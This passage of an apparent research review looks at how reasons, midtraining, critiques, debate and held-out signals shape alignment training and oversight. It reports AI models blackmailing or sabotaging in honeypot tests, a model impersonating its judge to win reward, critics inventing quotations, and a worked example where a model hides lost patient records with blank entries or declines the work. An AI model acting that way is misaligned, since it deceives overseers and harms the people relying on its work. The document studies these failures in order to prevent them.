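The gap between subrules and reasons is large for Qwen2.5 but only two points for Qwen3, which had little misuse left to prevent. Reasons probably help because a model can read a bare rule in several ways, and knowing the rule's purpose rules out readings that defeat that purpose. Reasons need to be specific too. According to The Decoder, concrete guidance worked better than general principles such as behaving like an ethical human.

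### Refusals with and without reasons

Anthropic reported similar results from training its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) started from a set of honeypots, which are traps that give a model a goal and an unethical way to reach it. The model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22% of cases on average.

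The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar trap and avoided it, but this reduced misalignment only to 15%. They then generated new examples with an added instruction, for instance to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to work openly within established rules. They removed the instruction before training. The assistant still avoided the trap in every example, but it was more likely to discuss its values and obligations. Training on these answers reduced misalignment to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

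In another dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. For example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defenses act more often without human approval. The assistant declines to name a new threshold, explains why the decision should involve the people responsible for the grid, and suggests ways to speed up their approval. Kutasov and colleagues matched the result of the 85 million tokens of traps with 3 million tokens of this advice.

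To build this dataset, Claude wrote scenarios based on sections of the constitution and improved the users' messages. It then drafted an answer, and a new instance of Claude rewrote the draft to fit the relevant section more closely. Without that rewrite, misalignment was 19% instead of about 1%.

These comparisons support the view that reasons matter, but they don't isolate the effect of the reasons. A rewrite guided by the constitution can also change the advice, its tone and its thoroughness. A cleaner test would keep the advice fixed and remove only the explanation.

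The advice dataset also shows why a good test score can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on traps like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Among the experimental models, the one trained on advice did best on a broader automated assessment, even though its training data least resembled the traps.

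### What fills the gaps in safety training

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the original misbehavior. Safety training might have rewarded it by accident, behavior learned in other training might have carried over to these situations, or safety training might have left a gap, so the model fell back on habits from pretraining. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Most of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, with no examples of an agent using tools.

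On this account, the model treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way stories about AI often go. To check this, the researchers changed the name of the AI in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though the rate of misbehavior was still high with the name Claude. Safety training had apparently tied good behavior partly to a character named Claude.

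Training a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that act according to the constitution also significantly reduced misalignment, even though the stories were not about blackmail or the other traps. In a larger experiment, documents about the constitution combined with positive stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

The diagnosis fits the finding that Gemma and Llama pass on their own leanings to reward models. The evidence for it is indirect, though, because good stories could help regardless of what caused the problem. The researchers also argue that misalignment fell during reinforcement learning, which makes it less likely that training caused it. But that run used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about whether training on programming or other skills contributed.

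### Tests by other groups

Both studies come from Anthropic or its fellows program, and they share three authors. Other groups have found the same effects in some settings and much weaker effects in others.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* applied similar methods to Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuning on advice conversations improved behavior on all four safety tests, and midtraining improved it on most of them. The team spent many weeks on midtraining before it worked. Early models could list the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation.

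The same project shows that good examples can teach the wrong rule. The researchers wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each of their examples was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?"

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a mostly negative result. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well, and another copy on documents about AIs behaving badly. The two copies differed on questions close to the documents, but not consistently on realistic chat and agent tests after reasoning training. The documents described fictional choices rather than a spec for the model itself, and no demonstrations of good behavior followed. The result is therefore compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that documents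 work best in combination with demonstrations.

A toy experiment raises a question about what the reasons contribute. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics answers that put the final result in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects.

| Sentence added to each training answer | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
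|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A neutral remark that the question belongs to a larger set | 62.5% |
| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |

The statement worked best, but a sentence that never mentioned boxes produced more than half of the gain. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this. Part of an improvement from adding an explanation may not come from its content, as with the unrelated mathematics solutions in Adhinarta and colleagues' experiment. The statement is also closer to a general rule than to a reason.

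They found better evidence for midtraining when they continued training two of Li and colleagues' models on unrelated, harmless examples. The model that had learned from demonstrations alone lost up to 88% of its improvement in agentic misalignment, while the midtrained model lost up to 39%. Each figure comes from a single run.

### A few examples against many documents

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied what happens when later examples contradict the documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter that shares work fairly or by choosing the cheapest crew. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both policies led to the same choice.

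When the policies later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, which agrees with the cheese experiment. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the assignments (2%) with ones where the cheapest crew was right and the charter's choice was wrong, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

The size of this effect is less surprising if we count only the examples that distinguish the two policies. Suppose the documents make the charter policy 1,000 times as likely as the cheapest-crew policy, and each conflicting example is ten times as likely under the cheapest-crew policy. After three such examples the policies are equally likely, and after a fourth the cheapest-crew policy is more likely. This is only an analogy for training, but it shows how a few clear cases can outweigh a large body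 of explanation. Moving the coin in a few training levels had a similar effect on Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agent.

Explanations also only partly made up for missing examples. In another experiment, the demonstrations covered five of the charter's seven clauses. Midtraining raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described those clauses without showing anyone applying them. An overseer who wants a model to follow a rule reliably should therefore include examples as well as the reason.

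### From documents to feedback

Explanatory feedback differs from all this training text because it responds to something the model has just done, so it can address the model's actual mistake rather than an anticipated one. But midtraining repeats the same reasons in thousands of forms, and one comment on one answer would probably change the weights much less.

The logic of the cheese experiment should still apply. When an overseer's judgments fit two rules equally well, a stated reason can favor one of them, if training makes the model learn from that reason. The final rewrite in the advice dataset comes closest to showing this with feedback. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the answers, another instance corrected them using the constitution, and Sonnet 4 was trained on the corrected versions. This resembles Song and colleagues' training on revisions, although the model never saw a critique of its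 draft.

Protection against bad rewards carries over least well. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that encourage cheating. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested this kind of conflict in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They taught gpt-oss-20b a constitution through documents, demonstrations and reinforcement learning, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests written in a particular format.

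Halfway through this training, the models with a constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same training. By the end, the rates were about the same. In 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model, the models with a constitution first reasoned that their rules did not apply, so they had not simply forgotten the rules.

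Khursheed and colleagues also compared constitutions that gave no reason for the rules, said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, or derived them from American interests. The choice made little difference to how often the models gave harmful answers or argued their rules away. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that reasons reduce policy misuse, but Li and colleagues did not reward their models for such misuse. Khursheed and colleagues trained only one small model, once per constitution. American interests may also be a poor reason for a rule against causing harm, and a more convincing reason might hold up better against the same rewards.

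## Overseers who can tell only that something is wrong

When a model's work is long and difficult, an overseer may know that it contains a fault but not where the fault is or why it occurred, and so be unable to give reasons. This can happen even when they can read everything the model did. *The Critical Horizon* (2026), a paper on supervising work with many steps, points out that judging whether each step is valid may require a human expert or a formal proof.

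Searching for the fault afterward takes a lot of work. An agent's record of a failed task may contain hundreds of steps, and one early decision may have caused the failure. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), people who trace such records by hand are often inconsistent, and even experts' labels are often ambiguous. Language models have not been reliable either. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three ways of prompting a model to find the decisive step succeeded between 4% and 26% of the time, although newer models may do better.

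### What a penalty leaves open in a 20-step plan

Suppose a model moves a clinic's patient records to a new system, following a 20-step plan it wrote. Step 13 deletes duplicate records, but it treats any two records with the same name as duplicates, so some patients' records are lost. The clinic's manager notices that the new system lists 9,940 patients instead of 10,000, but can't tell which step caused the loss and simply rejects the work.

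In GRPO, this verdict gives all 20 steps the same negative advantage. The model can avoid another penalty in at least three ways.

| Response | What the model does next time | What favors this response |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the fault | Identifies duplicates by patient number | Some attempts already do this, and only sound, finished work earns a reward |
| Avoid this kind of work | Declines to move records, or hands the job back | Declining costs nothing, and the model rarely finds the repair |
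| Change only what the manager noticed | Adds blank records until the totals match | The manager checks only the total, and hiding the loss is easier than preventing it |

Suppose that before training, 90% of the model's attempts contain the fault, 2% repair it, 6% decline the job and 2% hide the fault by adding blank records. If the manager rejects only the faulty attempts, the other three kinds earn equal rewards, so training preserves their relative proportions. With almost no penalty for drifting from the base model, the trained model declines 60% of the time, repairs the fault 20% of the time and hides it 20% of the time. The manager no longer has a reason to reject the work and might conclude that the model has learned to move records properly.

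Limited sampling makes avoidance more likely. A group of five attempts includes at least one refusal 27% of the time but at least one repair only 10% of the time. If a refusal is the only attempt in the group that passes, training also makes the 19 sound steps less probable, because no passing attempt contains them.

The manager can change these odds without understanding step 13. Rewarding only finished jobs removes the advantage of declining, leaving repairs and blank records equally common. Opening a few records would expose the blank ones, so only repairs would earn the reward.

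### Finding the fault by swapping steps

Repeated verdicts can also locate the fault. Suppose the clinic has a trusted version of each step, perhaps a slow manual procedure, and can test plans on a copy of the records. The manager first keeps the model's steps 1 to 10 and uses trusted versions of the rest. No patients are missing, so the fault must be in steps 11 to 20. The plan fails with the model's steps 1 to 15, so the fault is in steps 11 to 15. It works with the model's steps 1 to 12 but fails with steps 1 to 13, so the fault is in step 13.

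That search took four checks. Each check roughly halves the possibilities, and 2⁵ = 32, so five checks are enough to find any single fault in a 20-step plan. Ten would be enough for a 1,000-step plan. An overseer who could tell only that something was wrong can now tell the model where the fault is and show it a version of the step that works.

Errors in the verdicts increase the number of checks needed. If each verdict has a 10% chance of being wrong, all five are right only 59% of the time. Repeating each check three times and taking the majority verdict raises this to 87% but requires 15 checks. Repeating each check five times raises it to 96% and requires 25. These figures assume that the errors are independent. Repeating a check won't help a manager who never notices a certain kind of fault.

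If the plan has several faults, the same search finds the first one, because the plan starts to fail once that step is included. The manager can then replace that step, test the whole plan again and repeat the search if it still fails. For two faults, this takes up to 12 checks.

Faults are harder to locate when steps interact. Suppose step 4 writes dates with the day first and step 13 reads them with the month first, but each works with the trusted version of the other. The search above identifies step 13 as the fault, while a search that adds the model's steps from the end of the plan identifies step 4. Replacing either step repairs the plan, but the fault is the mismatch between them. Testing every pair of steps would take 190 checks.

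The method also depends on having trusted steps. A clinic with a complete trusted plan could just use it, so the search is worthwhile mainly when the trusted steps are too slow or costly for regular use. For work that no person or trusted program can do, some trusted steps may not exist.

### Overseers who see only part of what happened

The manager saw only a total and couldn't see the individual records. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied what a learner can infer from an overseer with such a limited view. In one example, an agent installs software and a person judges its work from a log. The agent can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. The person has to guess what happened, and judges each log by averaging the values of the possibilities, weighted by how likely each one seems.

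Suppose a log shows a successful installation, and the overseer thinks it equally likely that the agent worked openly or suppressed error messages. If working openly is worth 5 and suppressing errors is worth 1, the overseer values this log at 3. The log would also be valued at 3 if working openly were worth 0 and suppressing errors were worth 6. If this is the only relevant log, no number of the overseer's judgments can distinguish the two sets of values, although the second makes suppressing errors the better choice.

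Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let G be a list of the values of every possible course of events. Let B be a table with a row for each thing the overseer might see, containing the probability the overseer then assigns to each course of events. The overseer's comparisons depend on G only through the averages B·G. With unlimited comparisons and a correct B, a learner can therefore determine G except for an added constant and any change G′ such that

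B·G′ = 0

where G′ must also be a total that some reward for individual states could produce. In the example, G′ is −5 for working openly and +5 for suppressing errors. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such changes the ambiguity. Unlike potential shaping, these changes can alter which behavior is best.

The ambiguity disappears when any change to the values would alter at least one of the overseer's ratings. Suppose a second kind of log makes the overseer 90% confident that the agent worked openly. With values of 5 and 1, the overseer rates this log at 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6, while values of 0 and 6 would give 0.6. The learner can work out both values from the ratings of the two kinds of log, 3 and 4.6, but only if it knows the overseer's probabilities. If it assumes that the overseer saw everything, it will mistake these ratings for the true values of what the agent did.

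Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulated cases. Ordinary training, which assumes that the overseer sees everything, didn't find the best behavior in any of them. Training with a correct model of the overseer's beliefs found it in three, although in one of these the theory predicted that ambiguity would remain, and they attributed the success to luck. In the fourth, the ambiguity remained and the agent still hid errors. They also proved that without ambiguity, small errors in the model of the overseer's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

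People don't assign probabilities to every possible course of events in a complicated environment. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore assumes that an overseer judges work by a few features, and that the work's value is the sum of the features' values, each weighted by how strongly the feature is present. The overseer may be wrong about which features are present. In one example, a person evaluates code for validity, simplicity, syntax errors and security vulnerabilities. If the person overlooks a vulnerability in one piece of code and sees none in the others, the feedback contains no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, so even a reward that favors vulnerabilities is consistent with the feedback.

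This problem disappears if we add one piece of code in which the person notices a vulnerability. Suppose the person scores valid code at +4 and valid code with a visible vulnerability at −6. The learner can work out that a vulnerability lowers the score by 10, and that the code with the overlooked vulnerability should have scored −6 instead of +4. More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible piece of work are a weighted combination of features the overseer believed were present in the examples.

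An overseer's mistaken verdicts can thus teach a model the right values if the learner knows what the overseer believed. This condition is hard to meet, because someone or something has to know that the person missed the vulnerability. Lang and Forré suggest building models of people's beliefs from the internal representations of large AI models, but their theoretical paper does not test this.

### Critiques written by models

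A more direct approach is to have another model look for the fault and describe it. OpenAI trained such critics for code in 2024. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), the critics caught more bugs than people working alone and found errors in training data that people had rated flawless. They also reported bugs that didn't exist, though a person working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone.

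It is less clear that critics improve people's verdicts. In a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike, who worked on the project, described another test, in which people judged whether programs were correct without running them. Those who had a critic's help did better on average, but the difference could have been due to chance.

A detailed critique can also make overseers agree without making them right. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a scientific paper using the same AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The sample is tiny and nobody knows the correct rating, but people who rely on the same critique don't give independent judgments.

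*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how wrong critiques affect training. A model drafted video captions, then improved them using critiques written by trained experts. The researchers then trained an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to write captions, choose the better of two captions and write critiques.

To find out which qualities of a critique mattered, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro damage the experts' critiques in controlled ways. For example, an accurate critique might say that a man is wearing black, not white. The inaccurate version would say blue, not white, and the version without a fix would say only that he isn't wearing white. In the table, the caption score measures how closely the model's wording matched an expert-approved caption. Guessing would pick the better caption 50% of the time.

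| Critiques used in training | Caption score | Better caption identified |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' critiques after a second quality check | 18.2 | 89.8% |
| Experts' critiques before that check | 14.8 | 73.1% |
| Accurate, but without the fix | 13.4 | 67.2% |
| Accurate, but with a needed correction missing | 12.5 | 56.6% |
| Complete and with fixes, but partly inaccurate | 12.1 | 47.1% |
| Written by Gemini without seeing the video | 10.9 | 44.5% |

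The model learned more from true critiques that left out the fix than from critiques with a false fix. With inaccurate or invented critiques, it chose the better caption slightly less often than chance. An overseer who isn't sure what went wrong may therefore do better to say only what they know, even if that makes the feedback less specific.

Cen and colleagues relied on people to make sure the critiques were accurate. They selected annotators from more than 600 applicants, trained them for a month and paid reviewers bonuses for finding mistakes. This works for videos, where a trained person can check a critique by watching the clip again, but it wouldn't work if no reviewer could recognize the fault even after reading the critique.

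*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses a method better suited to an overseer who can only detect faults. A weak critic comments on a strong model's answer, and the strong model uses the comment to revise the answer. The comment enters training only if the revised answer is correct. The clinic's manager could test a critique of the 20-step plan by having the model apply it and checking whether the patients are still missing. Vague or irrelevant comments can pass this test when the model finds the repair by itself, so the paper adds a second check that the comment is relevant and useful. The verdict can also be wrong. If the manager looks only at the total, a critique that recommends adding blank records will pass.

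### Debate

In debate, models argue opposite sides before an overseer, so that one model can point out what another leaves out. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using human judges who weren't experts in the unfamiliar scientific and technological developments being debated. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

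The debates raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but the judges still chose the wrong statement more than 40% of the time. When a single copy argued for one of the answers, accuracy didn't improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Results were mixed when weaker models judged the debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop may be chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, another agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model decides whether it is correct. In three of five combinations of models, the judge did better after hearing from both models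 than from the proposer alone.

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. These conditions are a plausible hypothesis, not an established rule, because they rest on only five combinations. Later rounds of argument added almost nothing to the critic's first statement. In one of the two combinations where debate failed, researchers reviewed a set of correct verdicts and found that the judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of them without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. This suggests that a critic can make an overseer less careful.

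Those experiments measured verdicts but did not train on them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the Flash model also learned to play a critic, whose reward rose when the judge rejected the solution.

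Without a critic, the model learned to deceive the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and did not collapse. The baseline peaked at 72.6% and training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between them.

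The critic's explanations were less trustworthy than these results might suggest. Some identified steps the solution had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. One version of the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because objecting earned more reward. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations. Preliminary runs without a word limit failed because the critic won nearly every debate by writing at length. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer solved this but left less room to explain subtle errors.

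More detail thus made the critic more persuasive without making it more accurate. A debate judge has to check the explanation, and one that can't may reward a falsehood because it is more convincing. As Kenton and colleagues used debate, the solver also learns only from its share of the judge's votes, so debate improves the verdict but doesn't give the solver explanatory feedback. Using the critic's objections as comments in training would require a separate check that they are true.

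### Consistency checks

An overseer who doesn't know the right answer may know how two answers should be related. *The Art of Interrogation* (2026) uses such relationships to train models that answer questions about images. If a cup is to the left of a plate, it is to the right of the plate in a mirror image. A model that answers "left" for both pictures must be wrong about one, and the overseer can tell this without looking at either picture. Similarly, the clinic's manager could have the model move the records to the new system and back, then compare them with the originals.

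A failed check doesn't show which answer is wrong, so the overseer still knows only that something is wrong, although on a smaller question. A passed check can also be misleading, because a model that always confuses left and right gives opposite answers to the two pictures and passes every time.

Some methods reward a model for agreement among its own answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, warns that this provides no independent guarantee that the answers are correct. It cites research in which training on majority votes improved a model's performance at first, but performance then collapsed as the model learned to exploit its own labels. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) warns that if a model already misbehaves, training it for consistency can make the misbehavior harder to remove. Consistency checks are therefore most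 useful when known facts about the world, such as how mirrors work, determine how the answers should relate, and when the overseer has another way to catch consistent errors.

### Training for a better overseer than the one available

Developers can tell the model about the overseer's weaknesses instead of improving the overseer. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) label each training example with a description of its judge. After training, they use a label that describes a better judge than any the model encountered in training. They hope the model has learned how its behavior should depend on the judge and can extend this to the better one.

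In one experiment, models judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The reward for wrongly agreeing with the user ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 times the reward for correcting them, with a label for how easily the evaluator was swayed. The researchers then tested the models with a label for an evaluator who couldn't be swayed.

| Training | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
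|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Labels assigned at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The control with random labels shows that the content of the labels mattered, which several experiments on explanatory feedback left unclear. But the method was unreliable, since the model kept agreeing with users in three of the nine runs with correct labels.

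The second experiment trained a model on politically slanted articles, labeled by their slant. When asked for unbiased articles, the model gave even-handed responses 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels. The original model, which was not trained on the slanted articles, reached 82.0%. The labels therefore undid only part of the damage from the biased training data. The models used to write the training articles and grade the results were closely related, which may have affected the scores.

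Like Lang and Forré's approach, this requires someone to know how the overseer goes wrong. A developer could label the clinic's examples "The evaluator checks only the total number of patients", but only after realizing that the manager checks nothing else. No overseer in training meets the standard that the final label describes, so developers need a separate test to find out whether the model behaves as such an overseer would want.

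### Keeping some signals for testing

Developers can test a model without knowing why it fails. If a model loses patient records in 10% of jobs, a random sample of 400 jobs is enough to estimate that rate to within about 3 percentage points. A reliable verdict that something is wrong is as useful for this as detailed comments. In training, however, the same verdict doesn't specify whether the model should repair the fault, avoid the work or hide the problem. Developers could therefore train on some of their weak signals and keep others only for testing.

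Suppose the clinic also hears from patients whose records have disappeared. If these complaints are not used in training, they can reveal a model that has learned to make the totals match by adding blank records. But if training also penalizes complaints, the model might learn to lose the records of people who seldom call, and a drop in complaints would no longer show that the records are safe.

Kenton and colleagues' experiment is the closest available evidence for this policy. They kept the correct answers out of the baseline model's training and used them to measure accuracy, which was the only way they could see that the model was deceiving its judge. The judge's scores alone would have shown steady improvement. By contrast, OpenAI's user trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update was probably not independent of the training signal.

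In the same experiment, training directly on the correct answers produced the most accurate model, so a developer with plenty of reliable labels should use some of them for training. The argument for holding a signal back from training applies mainly when a model could satisfy the signal without doing the work properly.

Even very weak signals can be useful for measurement. A heart specialist may know that a patient's illness isn't a heart condition without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgments. Suppose each question has K options and the specialist rules out one of the wrong ones at random. A wrong answer from the model then matches the ruled-out option with probability 1 / (K − 1), so

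accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × m

where m is the share of questions on which the model chose the ruled-out option. With four options and m = 10%, the model's accuracy is 70%. In this example, the estimate needs about four times as many labels as one based on the correct answers. The paper also uses these labels for training.

Developers can test the overseer too. Leike recommends putting a flaw into an answer and seeing whether the overseer prefers the original. Nobody needs to know how good the original was, since the altered version is almost certainly worse. If an overseer notices only 60 of 100 planted flaws, its failure to find a flaw in other work is weak evidence that the work is sound. But Leike cautions that it is hard to make planted flaws resemble natural ones, so overseers may do better or worse on a model's real mistakes.

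A model can't learn from signals that the developer holds back. This matters most when judgments are scarce, as with the expert judgments that Ye and Benton tried to use sparingly. A test can also become less informative even if it is never used in training. If a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest complaints, that choice favors versions that avoid complaints by any means, including hiding faults. A held-out signal stays informative longer if the developer uses it to decide when to stop and investigate, and seldom to choose between models.
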